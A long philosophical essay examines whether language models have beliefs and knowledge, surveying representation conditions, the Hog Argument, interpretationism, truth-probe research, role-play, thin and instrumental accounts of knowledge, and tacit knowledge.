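Most accounts of knowledge treat it as a kind of belief. On these accounts, a language model that has no beliefs knows nothing, however many of its answers are true. A sceptic who could show that models have no beliefs would therefore not need to examine their accuracy or their sources. Anyone who thinks that models know things has to show that they have beliefs, or define knowledge without requiring belief.

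True output doesn't settle whether a model has beliefs, and philosophers sympathetic to the idea have argued for it in two very different ways. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein ask whether what researchers have found inside the models meets the conditions set by existing theories of mind. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever start from a chatbot's observable behavior and think its inner workings don't matter.

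### Five conditions on representation

A belief represents the world as being a certain way and is false if the world is not that way. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore first ask whether models have internal states that represent anything. Philosophers disagree about what makes a state a representation, so Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions from competing theories and argue that language models meet each of them.

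The state must carry information about what it represents, as smoke carries information about fire. On Fred Dretske's strict version, a state carries the information that p if and only if, given certain background conditions, P(p | state) = 1. Others require only that the state make p more probable. Researchers look for such information with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a chosen feature from a model's activations. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) used probes on Llama-2 models, which were trained only on text. The probes estimated the locations of cities and landmarks from the activations for their names, and the estimates, when plotted, closely matched real geography.

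A probe might pick up information that the model ignores. Jerry Fodor held that a representation must affect what the system does, and researchers can test for this by altering the activations and checking whether the output changes. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which Lasri and colleagues (2022) erased information about singular and plural from a model's activations. The model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects, for example at choosing "are" rather than "is" after "the keys to the cabinet". Similar edits changed the moves predicted by a network trained on the board game Othello.

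Fodor also required representations to affect behaviour in roughly the way that ordinary reasoning does. Musker and Pavlick (2023) gave GPT-4 short stories about objects that might or might not count as a mop or a pencil. People judge such cases more by an object's physical form and how someone uses it than by why it was made, and GPT-4's answers showed the same pattern. This is weaker evidence than the experiments with probes because it consists only of answers, and Musker and Pavlick did not conclude that GPT-4 builds causal models of the objects. There are also contrary results. Models of GPT-4o's generation, which are now old, failed simple variants of a well-known logic puzzle about what two people know of a third person's birthday. Millière and Buckner report that the best recent models can solve competition-level mathematics problems, though models that solve advanced problems can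 still fail variations on the question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers.

According to structural theories, the relations among internal states must mirror the relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Patel and Pavlick (2022) showed GPT-3 examples that paired the names of reddish colours with the three numbers computers use to encode a colour. GPT-3 could then give suitable numbers for shades of blue. It had never processed an image, so it must have learned from text how the colours relate. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure alone can't determine what a state is about, because different things can share a structure.

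The last condition is selection. A toad has a visual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects, and it has this state because toads with it caught more flies. On this theory, that history gives the state its function and makes it possible for the state to be wrong. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training selects as evolution does, since it keeps the weights that reduce error. Evolution works on random mutations and training does not, but they don't think this matters. Nanda and colleagues (2023) observed something like selection when they trained a network on clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 is 2. At first the network memorised its examples, scoring 100 per cent on those and poorly on new ones. After much more training, it had learned a general method for the sums, and the memorised answers had disappeared from its weights.

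Selection is the easiest of the five to dispute. Unlike clock arithmetic, which involves only numbers, a belief about tides has to be about the sea. Millière and Buckner share Mollo and Millière's doubt that next-token prediction alone could give an internal state the function of tracking the world.

The findings also come from different systems, and nobody has shown that any single internal state of one model meets all five conditions. Goldstein and Levinstein say that the conditions come in degrees and that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them to some extent, but they think language models meet them to a much higher degree. That seems right, and it makes it hard to maintain that a model contains only word frequencies, although a state can represent something without being a belief.

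### Why dispositions to act matter

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief, representationalists hold that a person believes something when she has a representation of it that plays the right role in her thinking. The role matters because someone who hopes for rain or imagines it also represents rain. Most accounts of that role connect belief with desire and action. On Robert Stalnaker's account, which is typical, to believe that P is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if P and one's other beliefs were true. A woman who believes that it will rain and wants to stay dry takes an umbrella. If she doesn't care about getting wet, she may not take one, even though she has the same belief.

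Goldstein and Levinstein also ask whether models have stable dispositions to act, but find the evidence inconclusive. They don't think that producing only text, as most models do, rules out beliefs. A person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs, and models act in fairly complex ways through text. For example, Mei and colleagues (2024) had models play the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. An early version of ChatGPT tended to offer more as proposer if it had already played the responder.

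Coding agents are a stronger example. They break a task into parts, edit several files, run tests and change the plan when a test fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believed the fault was in one file, found that it wasn't, and looked in another.

Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for caution about this description. The agent's goals come from a user's instructions. Each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, so the agent doesn't build up a lasting set of beliefs. And Millière (2025) has argued that post-training produces only shallow tendencies, which vary with the prompt and don't form a coherent set of values. The first reason isn't very strong, because an employee's goals at work also come from someone else. The second applies less to systems that save notes between sessions, and a belief that lasts only an hour is still a belief. The third is more serious,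 because under Stalnaker's definition an observer can work out what an agent believes only if she has some idea of what it wants. If the agent's apparent goals change with each prompt, the same action will fit many different combinations of belief and desire.

### The whole hog argument

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend a much bolder conclusion, which is that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent with beliefs, knowledge, desires and plans. They call their case for it the Hog Argument, and it has two premises:

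1. ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. For example, if someone asks it for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells her that it is Paris.
2. Abilities like these come with others. If something can be relied on to get many different questions about a subject right, it has knowledge of that subject, and whatever has knowledge also has beliefs. Answering is an action, actions require intentions, and intentions require goals.

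Cappelen and Dever argue that models have knowledge and, since knowledge requires belief, also have beliefs. Sceptics usually rely on the same premise to argue that models know nothing because they have no beliefs.

They stress that the links in the second premise are evidence, not definitions. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we can reasonably conclude that he is the murderer, even though he might be innocent. Similarly, they think Searle's room and Bender and Koller's octopus show at most that something without a mind could give good answers. To defeat the argument, a critic has to name a feature that minds need and show that language models lack it.

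Mistakes alone don't show that a model has no beliefs. Cappelen and Dever point out that children give irrelevant answers and make things up, and that adults remember events that never happened, yet nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from one absurd answer that a model has no mind, but it doesn't address mistakes so widespread that no belief would explain the answers.

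Cappelen and Dever expect many philosophers to object that we need a theory of understanding before we can say whether ChatGPT understands anything. They reply that science rarely works like that. A biologist can find frogs without a theory of what makes something a frog, and people find out whether someone speaks Mandarin by getting a Mandarin speaker to talk to her. The comparison is partly fair, but biologists could start with animals that everyone agreed were frogs, while the two sides here dispute whether a chatbot is a clear case of something that understands.

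### Where a critic can refuse

A critic can reject the first premise by saying that ChatGPT only appears to answer questions. Cappelen and Dever reply that people are excellent at detecting minds, and would put their success rate well above 99 per cent. People rarely attribute thoughts to a refrigerator or mistake a colleague for a mindless object.

This record is less impressive than it sounds, because until recently nearly everything that could hold a conversation was human, and people would have done just as well by treating conversation as proof of a mind. Their record with refrigerators doesn't show how well they would judge a fluent machine that had no mind. The closest earlier case is Eliza, which Cappelen and Dever say didn't fool people for long. They mention a vice-president who typed to it without knowing it was a program and called the conversation ridiculous after four of its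 sentences, but this shows only that he could recognise bad conversation.

Proponents also cite the way people talk. Cheng and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 600,000 research papers and thousands of news articles, and found that human-like descriptions of technology were becoming more common, especially in papers about language models. People can use such descriptions without meaning them literally, as when they say a lawnmower is being uncooperative. Cappelen and Dever argue that people do mean them literally when they talk about chatbots. Even if that is right, people can be mistaken in what they sincerely say, however many of them say it.

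Another critic accepts that the chatbot answers questions but rejects the links between answering and other mental states. She might agree that Claude answered her question about the capital of Spain but deny that it knows what the capital is. Cappelen and Dever say that Claude's correct answers would then look like an unexplained fluke. They also accuse her of special pleading, since she would accept the same answer from a person as evidence of knowledge.

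The answer need not be a fluke, though. The training text often names Madrid as the capital of Spain, so training made that answer likely. Cappelen and Dever could respond that a schoolchild also says "Madrid" because of what she has read. The critic would then have to explain how the child's learning differs from the model's, and neither side seems able to settle that without examining what goes on inside the model. Cappelen and Dever had hoped to avoid this, since they say their answers don't depend on the details of how ChatGPT works.

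The link from knowledge to belief can also be challenged. Radford thought that Albert, the man in his example, knew the date of Queen Elizabeth's death without believing it, and Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, also suggests that knowledge doesn't require belief. Cappelen and Dever need only the weaker claim that things that know something usually believe it, which is surely true of people. A critic can still say that language models are too unusual for this claim to apply to them, but she then needs to explain what makes them an exception.

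### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

Cappelen and Dever treat a model's answers as evidence that it has beliefs. Interpretationists, of whom Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson are the best known, think behaviour and belief are more closely connected. On their view, a system has beliefs and desires when these best explain its behaviour and the behaviour is complex enough to need such an explanation. The system doesn't also need internal states of any particular kind. Lederman and Mahowald take this approach to the puzzle of how models can name things they have just made. They propose that a model has beliefs and intentions if these give the most tractable explanation of what it does.

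Suppose an AI travel assistant schedules a museum visit for Wednesday, declines to book tickets for Tuesday, and suggests a different museum to a user who is free only on Tuesday. The simplest explanation is that it believes the museum is closed on Tuesdays and wants the user to have a successful trip. An interpretationist would accept this explanation if it also fit the assistant's behavior in new situations. If the assistant booked Tuesday tickets for the next user who worded the request slightly differently, the case for the belief would be much weaker.

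Eric Schwitzgebel defends a related view he calls superficialism. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, he treats belief as a certain mix of dispositions, including dispositions to think and have experiences as well as to behave. Someone who believes that the museum is closed on Tuesdays will tend to say so and to stay away that day. She will also infer that a friend who claims to have visited on a Tuesday is mistaken, and will feel surprised if she sees people going in on a Tuesday.

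People can have some of these dispositions without the rest. *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore 2023) rejects the theory but describes one of its best examples. Ben gets an email saying that a bridge on his way to work is closed. He complains to his wife and starts planning another route, but then sets off towards the bridge as usual. Schwitzgebel thinks it isn't quite right to say either that Ben believes the bridge is closed or that he doesn't. He takes the same view of someone who sincerely says that all races are equally intelligent but often acts as if they were not.

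A model could be in Ben's position. A coding agent, for example, might report that it has deleted a file and then try to open it. Schwitzgebel would ask how much of the usual pattern for a belief the model fits, and the answer could differ from one belief to another. If models have no experiences, they can't feel surprise, so they would only partly fit the pattern for any belief. How much this matters depends on how much feelings should count compared with actions and inferences. An interpretationist can leave feelings out, but can credit a model with beliefs only if it has goals that make sense of its actions.

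### Four standards for an internal belief

Someone who thinks that a belief is an internal state will want to find it inside the model. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann (2024) proposed four standards that such a state should meet. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, set them out as follows:

- **Accuracy**: the states should be true in cases where we would expect the system to have true beliefs.
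- **Coherence**: they should fit together. For example, a model that represents a sentence as true should represent its negation as false, and a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should change its answers to related questions.
- **Uniformity**: they should occur across different subjects, and not just in geography, for instance.
- **Use**: the model should typically draw on them when producing its output.

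The main candidates are states that seem to mark sentences as true or false, and researchers look for them with truth probes. They run sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary" through a model, record the activations at one layer, and label each set of activations "true" or "false". They then train the probe on these without showing it the sentences. In the simplest kind, the probe computes a score

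s = w · a + b

where a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The probe classifies the sentence as true if s is positive. If this works, w picks out a "truth direction", meaning that activations for true sentences tend to lie further along it than activations for false ones.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes that did well on simple statements. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that probes of this kind did worse than chance on negations of the statements they had learned from. The probes therefore failed the standards of accuracy and coherence, since a state that marks both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true isn't tracking truth. Millière and Buckner suggest that such a probe may have learned something superficial, such as whether a sentence is a simple, positive statement of the sort found on Wikipedia.

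### What later probes found

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found the same failure in only part of the network. The researchers trained probes on simple affirmative statements at each layer and tested them on negated ones. They used a score that is 1 for perfect separation, 0.5 for guessing, and 0 for getting everything backwards. By layer 4, the probes were nearly perfect on affirmative statements, but those from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0 on negated ones. Probes from the middle layers worked well on both kinds.

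A score of 0 is more informative than a score of 0.5, because a probe that is always wrong must be responding to something systematic. It may detect whether Paris and France belong together and ignore the word "not", so that it classifies "Paris is not in France" as true and "Paris is not in Japan" as false. If so, the early layers contain the fact about Paris but haven't yet combined it with the negation, and a researcher who looked only at those layers would wrongly conclude that the model has no general representation of truth.

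Bürger and colleagues offer an explanation that fits this well. They think models have two directions related to truth. One is general and separates true sentences from false ones whether or not they contain a negation. The other also separates them, but gives the opposite answer when the sentence is negated. Both work equally well on affirmative sentences, so a probe trained only on those may learn the second direction instead of the general one. According to Bürger and colleagues, the general direction also works for new statements and unfamiliar topics.

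*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. It tests this by comparing Llama models of increasing ability, from a 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 to a 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. If this is right, a failure in a small model is weak evidence about larger ones. Marks and Tegmark (2024) had already argued that sufficiently large models have a clear truth direction that carries over from one set of statements to another. By changing activations along that direction, they also made a model treat true statements as false and false ones as true.

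Friedman and Duede conclude that these results suggest an internal state that meets the standards of accuracy and uniformity. Coherence is less clear, since handling "not" is only one of the ways beliefs should fit together. Marks and Tegmark's interventions are some evidence of use, because they show that researchers can change a model's answers by altering the state. But a belief should also guide the model's behaviour when nobody intervenes, and Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence on this point unclear.

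Friedman and Duede also see a problem that better probes might not solve. In the sentences that researchers use, truth nearly always coincides with other properties, such as being what experts widely believe, so a probe trained on those sentences could be detecting truth or one of the other properties. To find out which, researchers would need sentences in which truth and the other properties don't coincide, such as popular misconceptions or claims that experts once accepted and later found to be false.

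### Playing a role

A chatbot will argue that the earth is flat if a user asks it to play a flat-earther, then explain the earth's curvature if she asks it to play an astronomer. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) have proposed thinking of chatbots as playing roles, which suggests an objection to the claim that models have beliefs. The helpful assistant that answers ordinary questions may also be a role, one that developers chose in post-training. Unlike an actor, the model may have no beliefs of its own apart from the roles it plays.

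Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that one way to handle unstable behaviour is to say that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. The agent that plays chess on Tuesday wants to win and has no interest in the poetry that the same model wrote on Monday. This works fairly well for chess and poetry but badly for a model playing a flat-earther, because it seems to imply that a user can make an agent believe the earth is flat just by asking it to pretend.

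Their other suggestion is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and beliefs that its output doesn't always express. The flat-earther's speeches would then be closer to lies or acting than to sincere assertions. Truth probes could help test this. If the activations for "the earth is flat" stay on the false side while the model argues for it, the model resembles an actor with beliefs of her own. If they move to the true side when the model takes on the role, the objection looks much stronger.

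Even if a result were stable, the model might merely accept things rather than believe them. Friedman and Duede raise this possibility, using "accept" in Michael Bratman's sense. A barrister may accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of a trial, and argue and plan accordingly, without believing it. Acceptance guides behaviour and has to be fairly consistent, so it could meet several of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. But it changes with what is at stake, while belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts. Friedman and Duede think that current probes are too crude to distinguish the two, and that researchers will have to vary the evidence and the stakes and see how the model behaves. Probes could still be useful in such experiments, but not as a substitute for them.

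### Changing the wording

A model's answers can also change when a user rewords a question slightly. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs. It is a problem for nearly every theory in this debate, because each requires some kind of stability for belief. Interpretationists require behaviour that makes sense as the pursuit of a goal, Schwitzgebel requires a reasonably consistent set of dispositions, and representationalists require an internal state that reliably guides output.

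The replies to the role-play objection are less convincing here. If a user asks "When did the war end?" and then "In what year was the war over?", it is hard to believe that the second question has created a new agent. The model also has no obvious reason to lie in response to only one of the questions.

A better reply is that human beliefs are less stable than philosophers' examples suggest. Some philosophers think beliefs are fragmented, so that a person may have access to a belief in one situation but not in another. For example, someone may be unable to tell a visitor the name of a street but recognise it at once on a map. If human beliefs can work like this, a model could have beliefs even though some of its answers are inconsistent. But this reply needs a limit, because if every change of wording could reveal a new fragment, no pattern of answers, however chaotic, would count against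 belief.

Researchers can measure how unstable a model's answers are, and Goldstein and Levinstein call for more experiments of this kind, such as changing the prompts in a game to see whether the model keeps to its strategy. Researchers could also test individual facts by asking about each one in many wordings and giving the model tasks that depend on it. A model might name Paris as the capital of France in every wording and plan a trip to the French parliament accordingly, but give three different dates for a minor battle. The case for saying it has a belief would then be much stronger for Paris than for the battle.

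## The argument that models know things in a thinner sense

A teacher who wonders how many of her pupils know that Vienna is the capital of Austria can count the right answers without finding out what evidence each pupil has. In 2002 John Hawthorne used an example like this to suggest that "know" has a weak everyday sense, which requires only true belief. In this sense, a language model that reliably answers "Vienna" may also count as knowing the capital.

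The middle position in this debate is that models know things, but in a less demanding sense than most epistemologists apply to people. This would explain why a chatbot's answers are worth having without attributing to it the full set of beliefs, desires and plans that Cappelen and Dever see in it. Defenders of this position have to say which requirements for knowledge they are dropping. They need to drop enough for models to qualify, but not so many that a pocket calculator does too.

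### Five definitions

Computer scientists often write about the knowledge in a model without saying what they mean by it. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, reviewed standard definitions from epistemology, worked out how each might apply to a language model, and found gaps and inconsistencies in the way their own field uses the word. In outline, with M for the model and p for a proposition, M knows p if and only if:

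1. (true belief) p is true, and M believes p in a sense strong enough to exclude isolated guesses;
2. (justified true belief) p is true, M believes p, and M is justified in believing p;
3. (knowledge as basic) M is in a state of knowing p, which has no analysis into belief plus other conditions;
4. (virtue) M believes p, and the belief comes from intellectual virtue;
5. (prediction) p is true, and M's belief that p helps it to make correct predictions.

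The true-belief definition, which sounds like the easiest to meet, still requires more of a model than producing a true sentence. Crispin Sartwell, who defended the definition in the early 1990s, had to answer the objection that a lucky guess is not knowledge. He replied that someone who guesses doesn't really believe what she says, because a belief has to fit with other things she believes and commit her to something. By this standard, a model's other answers also have to fit with the true sentence.

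The virtue definition comes from Linda Zagzebski and requires more than the ability in Sosa's definition. Her intellectual virtues, such as open-mindedness and care, include the motive of wanting to get at the truth. It is hard to see how a model could qualify unless it wants something.

Most of these definitions mention belief, so someone who denies that models have beliefs will think models fail nearly all of them. The definitions are more useful to someone who grants that models have beliefs, at least for the sake of argument, and wants to find out what they still lack.

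The platypus, a mammal that lays eggs, shows how the verdicts can differ. Suppose a small model answers that platypuses lay eggs, whatever the wording of the question, and correctly predicts that a biologist who opens a breeding burrow may find eggs. It also classifies the platypus as a mammal. But when asked whether any mammals lay eggs, it answers no.

This model meets the prediction definition, at least for questions about burrows. It may also have a justified true belief if a reliable process is enough for justification, since learning from zoology texts mostly produces true answers about animals. It doesn't clearly meet the true-belief definition, because its three answers contradict one another, and anyone who really believed that platypuses are mammals and lay eggs should give up the third answer. It fails the virtue definition if virtue includes caring about contradictions. If knowledge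 is basic, the example doesn't help much, because there are no separate conditions to check.

A child could give the same three answers. She may have learned at school that mammals give birth to live young, and about platypuses at a zoo, without ever connecting the two. Most people would still say she knows that platypuses lay eggs. So it would be unfair to require a model to believe everything that follows from its beliefs. No person does. Someone can know the axioms of arithmetic without knowing all the theorems. A reasonable version of the true-belief definition would require belief in only the more obvious consequences, and a model could then meet it for some subjects and not for others.

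### What Nozick and Williamson required

Fierro and colleagues associate justified true belief with Robert Nozick, and knowledge as a basic state with Timothy Williamson. Neither philosopher's own view is easy to turn into a test for language models.

Nozick did not defend justified true belief. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), he replaced the justification condition with two conditions about what the person would believe if things were different. S knows p if and only if:

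1. p is true;
2. S believes p;
3. if p were false, S would not believe p;
4. if circumstances were slightly different but p were still true, S would still believe p.

On Nozick's account, a belief amounts to knowledge when it tracks the fact, so a researcher should look at whether a model's answer would have been different if the fact had been different. A model that can't defend its answer that platypuses lay eggs could still meet Nozick's conditions, because if platypuses gave birth to live young, zoologists would have written that instead, and the model would have learned it from them.

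Suppose a model whose training ended a year ago says that a museum closes on Tuesdays. The answer is still true, and the model learned it from the best possible source, the museum's own website. But the model would have given the same answer if the museum had changed its closing day last month, so it fails Nozick's third condition. A model that gives different answers when the question is reworded may fail the fourth.

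Nozick also took account of how someone forms a belief. In one of his examples, a grandmother sees that her grandson is well when he visits. If he had been ill, her family would have told her he was fine to spare her worry, and she would still have believed he was well. But she knows he is well because she can see him, and she would have noticed if she had looked at him when he was ill. Similarly, a model that looks up the museum's opening hours today could know them by that method, though it didn't know them from its weights.

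Williamson denied that knowledge can be analysed into simpler concepts. He thought of it as a mental state that someone can have only towards truths, and of seeing or remembering that something is true as specific ways of knowing it. Whether a network has a separate store of facts doesn't settle whether it knows them in his sense, because his claim wasn't about storage. His account also isn't a thin one, since it implies that anything without a mind has no knowledge.

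Fierro and colleagues also asked about 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists which definitions of knowledge they preferred and whether language models can really be said to know. The answers are evidence of how specialists use the word "know", which matters because the dispute is partly about the word. They are much weaker evidence about what happens inside any particular model. The survey also dates from 2024, when GPT-4 was the usual example, and no later survey seems to have repeated the questions.

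Their proposal that researchers match the test for knowledge to the definition they have in mind is more useful in the long run. A high score on a quiz about animals is good evidence of knowledge in the predictive sense, but it gives little evidence about whether the answers cohere and none about intellectual virtue.

### Knowledge as the use of an instrument

Most people who own a television know how to use the remote. They know which button turns up the volume and which one brings up the list of films, but they may have no idea that the remote sends pulses of infrared light. They don't need to know how it works to use it.

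In *From task structures to world models* (2023), the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul, both at Yale, propose that language models have "instrumental knowledge". They define this knowledge by a set of abilities and contrast it with the "worldly" knowledge that people have. A model's instrument is next-word generation, which it can use to summarise a report, translate a letter or answer a question about tides.

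A defender of this idea could set it out in parallel with the traditional analysis of knowledge:

1. Generating the next word is an instrument for carrying out tasks.
2. A model has an instrumental belief that p if it is disposed to use this instrument in the way that would succeed if p were true. For example, it completes sentences about the cause of tides with "the moon", and draws on the same information when planning a sailing trip.
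3. An instrumental belief is justified if using the instrument in this way reliably succeeds.
4. If p is also true, the model has instrumental knowledge that p.

In this thinner sense, knowledge requires only a pattern of use, which counts as belief, and a record of success, which counts as justification much as it does for reliabilists. A model can therefore know something without feeling convinced of it or having firsthand experience of it.

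A weakness in the comparison with the remote is that it is less clear who or what is using next-word generation. A person who picks up a remote is separate from it and already has her own goals and beliefs. If the model is the user, it needs something like goals, which a minimal account was supposed to do without. If the user is the person typing the question, the instrumental knowledge seems to be that person's.

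Goddu, Noë and Thompson choose the second answer in *LLMs don't know anything*, a 2024 reply to Yildirim and Paul. They say that a map does not know the way home and an abacus is not clever at arithmetic. They argue that the people who make and use these tools have the knowledge, and that language models are more like the tools than the people. On this view a model isn't ignorant either, because it isn't the sort of thing that can be ignorant or well informed.

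This comparison doesn't work as well for machines that get results nobody else could. A good chess program can find a winning move that neither its programmers nor its owner would have found or could explain. If all the knowledge belongs to the makers and users, nobody knew that the move was good until the program found it. Goddu and colleagues could accept this and say that the program produced something people can gain knowledge from. But they can't explain the program's success by saying that somebody already had the knowledge.

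Goddu and colleagues also object to the term "instrumental", which psychologists normally use for what a person or animal learns by acting and seeing what happens, as when a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food. They argue that prediction, however good, can never provide this kind of knowledge. In their example, coloured lights on a wall go green, yellow, red, green, yellow, red. Someone watching can predict that green comes next, but might not know that the lights come from a traffic signal outside, or what would change the sequence. They think people come to understand causes by acting on the world to get what they need and want.

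This is a good objection to inferring causal knowledge directly from correct predictions. Yildirim and Paul take a model's appropriate answers as evidence that it has inferred the structure of the task, and suggest that this structure may reflect real things and processes. They admit that the idea takes "a leap of faith". Someone who predicts the lights correctly might have worked out that there is a traffic signal, or only memorised the order.

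The objection is weaker against models that developers have trained by trial and error. A coding agent in training may change a program and run the tests, and the training process then adjusts its weights according to whether they pass. This is closer to the rat and the lever than to watching lights on a wall. Goddu and colleagues would say that the developers chose the task and decided what counts as success, so the model still isn't pursuing anything of its own. But that objection is about agency, and it doesn't show that the model has learned only which events follow which.

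### Calculators and changes of subject

A calculator reliably answers "12" when someone divides 84 by 7, and a thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets cold. If instrumental knowledge requires only reliable success, the calculator knows some arithmetic and the thermostat knows that the room is cold. A defender could accept this, since a notion can be useful and still apply to very simple things. But then we would learn almost nothing interesting about language models by saying they have instrumental knowledge, and the dispute would move to what distinguishes them from thermostats.

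Requiring flexibility as well is better. A thermostat does only one thing with the temperature, while a model can use the information that Vienna is the capital of Austria to answer a quiz, correct a letter, plan a visit to the Austrian parliament, or explain why a different answer is wrong. The model also acquired this information through training, whereas an engineer designed the thermostat's response. Flexibility comes in degrees, so this requirement won't draw a sharp line, and a system that controls the heating in a large office building might fall in between. But the requirement excludes the thermostat, and it fits Yildirim and Paul's suggestion that models could recover worldly knowledge to varying degrees, depending on how much a task calls for an internal model of the world.

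Other critics say that a thin definition of knowledge describes something other than knowledge. Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, argue that attributing human-like knowledge to a language model is a category mistake, like asking what colour a number is. They propose a separate term, "knowledgeS" (simulated knowledge), for the structured text that models produce in response to complex tasks.

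Krzanowski and Lipińska's argument relies heavily on its definition of belief. They define belief as a mental state that only humans and some animals have, and conclude that machines have no beliefs and so don't meet the traditional conditions for knowledge. Someone who thinks that models have beliefs would reject the definition. Krzanowski and Lipińska also confine their argument to justified true belief, and note that reliabilism could allow knowledge to be attributed to animals and machines. So they don't rule out the accounts of knowledge that a defender of the thinner sense would use.

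The worry about changing the subject is still reasonable. Physicists use "work" for force multiplied by distance, so someone who holds a heavy box still for an hour does no work on it. This rarely misleads anyone, because physicists don't go on to draw conclusions about work in the ordinary sense. But people do tend to draw the usual conclusions from "know". If a computer scientist shows that a model knows the capital of Austria in the predictive sense, and a newspaper reports that models know things, many readers will assume that the model has reasons and would notice if it were wrong. A new word could prevent this. "KnowledgeS" doesn't quite fit, because it applies to the output text, and most people who ask whether models know anything are asking about the system that produced it.

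### Libraries and librarians

A librarian might know when Shakespeare was born, but few people would say that a library knows, even if its books contain the date. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), the philosopher Lederman and the linguist Mahowald ask which of the two a language model resembles. The library view comes from the psychologist Alison Gopnik and her co-authors, who describe models as a "cultural technology", like printing, that passes on what people have already written. Lederman and Mahowald call a version of this view bibliotechnism.

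If models are like libraries, they have knowledge only in the sense that an encyclopedia does. An encyclopedia contains information that people can look up, but it doesn't believe any of it. The obvious objection is that models, unlike libraries, produce sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald first defend the library view against this objection.

Lederman and Mahowald start with the example of a photocopier. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", her words refer to the poet because she meant them to. A photocopy of the page also refers to him, because the right chain of causes connects it to what she wrote. This would be true even if the page had fallen out of the book into a broken copier that was running by accident. They call the copy's meaning derivative.

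They then consider a program that draws single words at random from a large collection of text. Each word has derivative meaning, because it is copied from the collection. But if the program produces "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they think the string as a whole means nothing, since the words are in that order only by chance. It is like a sentence that the wind has blown into sand dunes.

A slightly better program takes a real sentence and replaces any name in it with another name from the collection. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This is false and probably new, but it means something. The words come from one source and the grammatical structure from another, and the program reliably preserves that structure. As a rough test of whether a program preserves a feature, Lederman and Mahowald suggest asking whether the output would have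 the feature if the input had it, and would lack it if the input did not. On this account, a new sentence can inherit its meaning, and a language model is a much more elaborate version of such a program.

So the novelty of a model's sentences is not a good reason to prefer the librarian. Lederman and Mahowald think new names are a better reason. Suppose a user asks a model to draw a small scene out of typed characters and name each figure. The model calls one of them Tolliver and later says that Tolliver is standing left of the tree. People have used the name before, but never for this figure, so the model can't have inherited the reference from them.

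A defender of the library view could say that the name refers to nothing until the user reads it, or that the model inherits a general practice of naming things. Lederman and Mahowald reply that such additions complicate the view and so weaken the case for it. It is simpler to say that the model intended to name the figure and believes that it is beside the tree. They recognise that this supports the librarian view only for someone who gives some credence to interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if these explain its behaviour well.

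Even if the argument succeeds, it shows rather little about knowledge. A model that can name a figure in its own drawing might have beliefs about that drawing and still store facts about Shakespeare as a library does, without knowing them.

### Tacit knowledge

English speakers say "a big red bus" and not "a red big bus", but few can state the rule. In the 1960s Noam Chomsky explained people's ability to speak by their tacit knowledge of grammar, which guides what they say although they can't put it into words. This is an attractive way to describe language models too, because they write grammatical English and there is fairly robust evidence that they represent grammar internally.

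W. V. Quine raised a problem for Chomsky in 1970. Many different sets of rules can fit the same behaviour, so if a speaker can't tell us which rules she follows, it is unclear what makes one set the right one. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding 2025) gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers might equally fit the rule that cats have pointy ears or the rule that cats have slitted pupils. Conforming to both rules doesn't show that the network has learned either.

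Budding adopts an answer that Martin Davies gave in 1990. Tacit knowledge of a rule is more than conforming to it, but less than having it written down in a database, as older AI systems did. It requires three things:

- **Semantic description**: the system's inputs and outputs are about something, as sentences are.
- **Causal systematicity**: inputs that have something in common in their meaning lead to their outputs through a common internal cause.
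- **Syntactic structure**: those inputs share some internal property that brings the common cause into play.

Suppose a network completes sentences about landmarks with "Paris" or "Berlin". It might have memorised each sentence separately, or it might use one mechanism for every sentence about the Eiffel Tower and another for every sentence about the Brandenburg Gate. A user couldn't tell which from the answers, but researchers can answer Quine with an experiment that distinguishes the two. Altering the Eiffel Tower mechanism should change the answers to all the sentences about the tower together, whereas altering the process behind one memorised sentence should leave the others as they were.

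Davies himself thought that neural networks of this general type could not have tacit knowledge. They represent the word "coffee" a little differently in "a cup of coffee" and in "drinking coffee", so no single internal property is common to all inputs about coffee. Budding replies that an exact match isn't necessary. Language models represent inputs with similar meanings in similar ways, and she thinks this similarity is enough for the same mechanism to process those inputs.

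Similar representations don't guarantee a common mechanism, so Budding's case depends on experiments. She relies mainly on one by Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022), who edited the weights of GPT-J, an early language model, to change a single fact about a subject. The change usually carried over to other wordings and mostly left unrelated facts alone, which is roughly what one would expect from a common cause. Budding calls the evidence preliminary, and her later thesis, *What do language models know when they know language?* (2025), still describes it as promising but preliminary.

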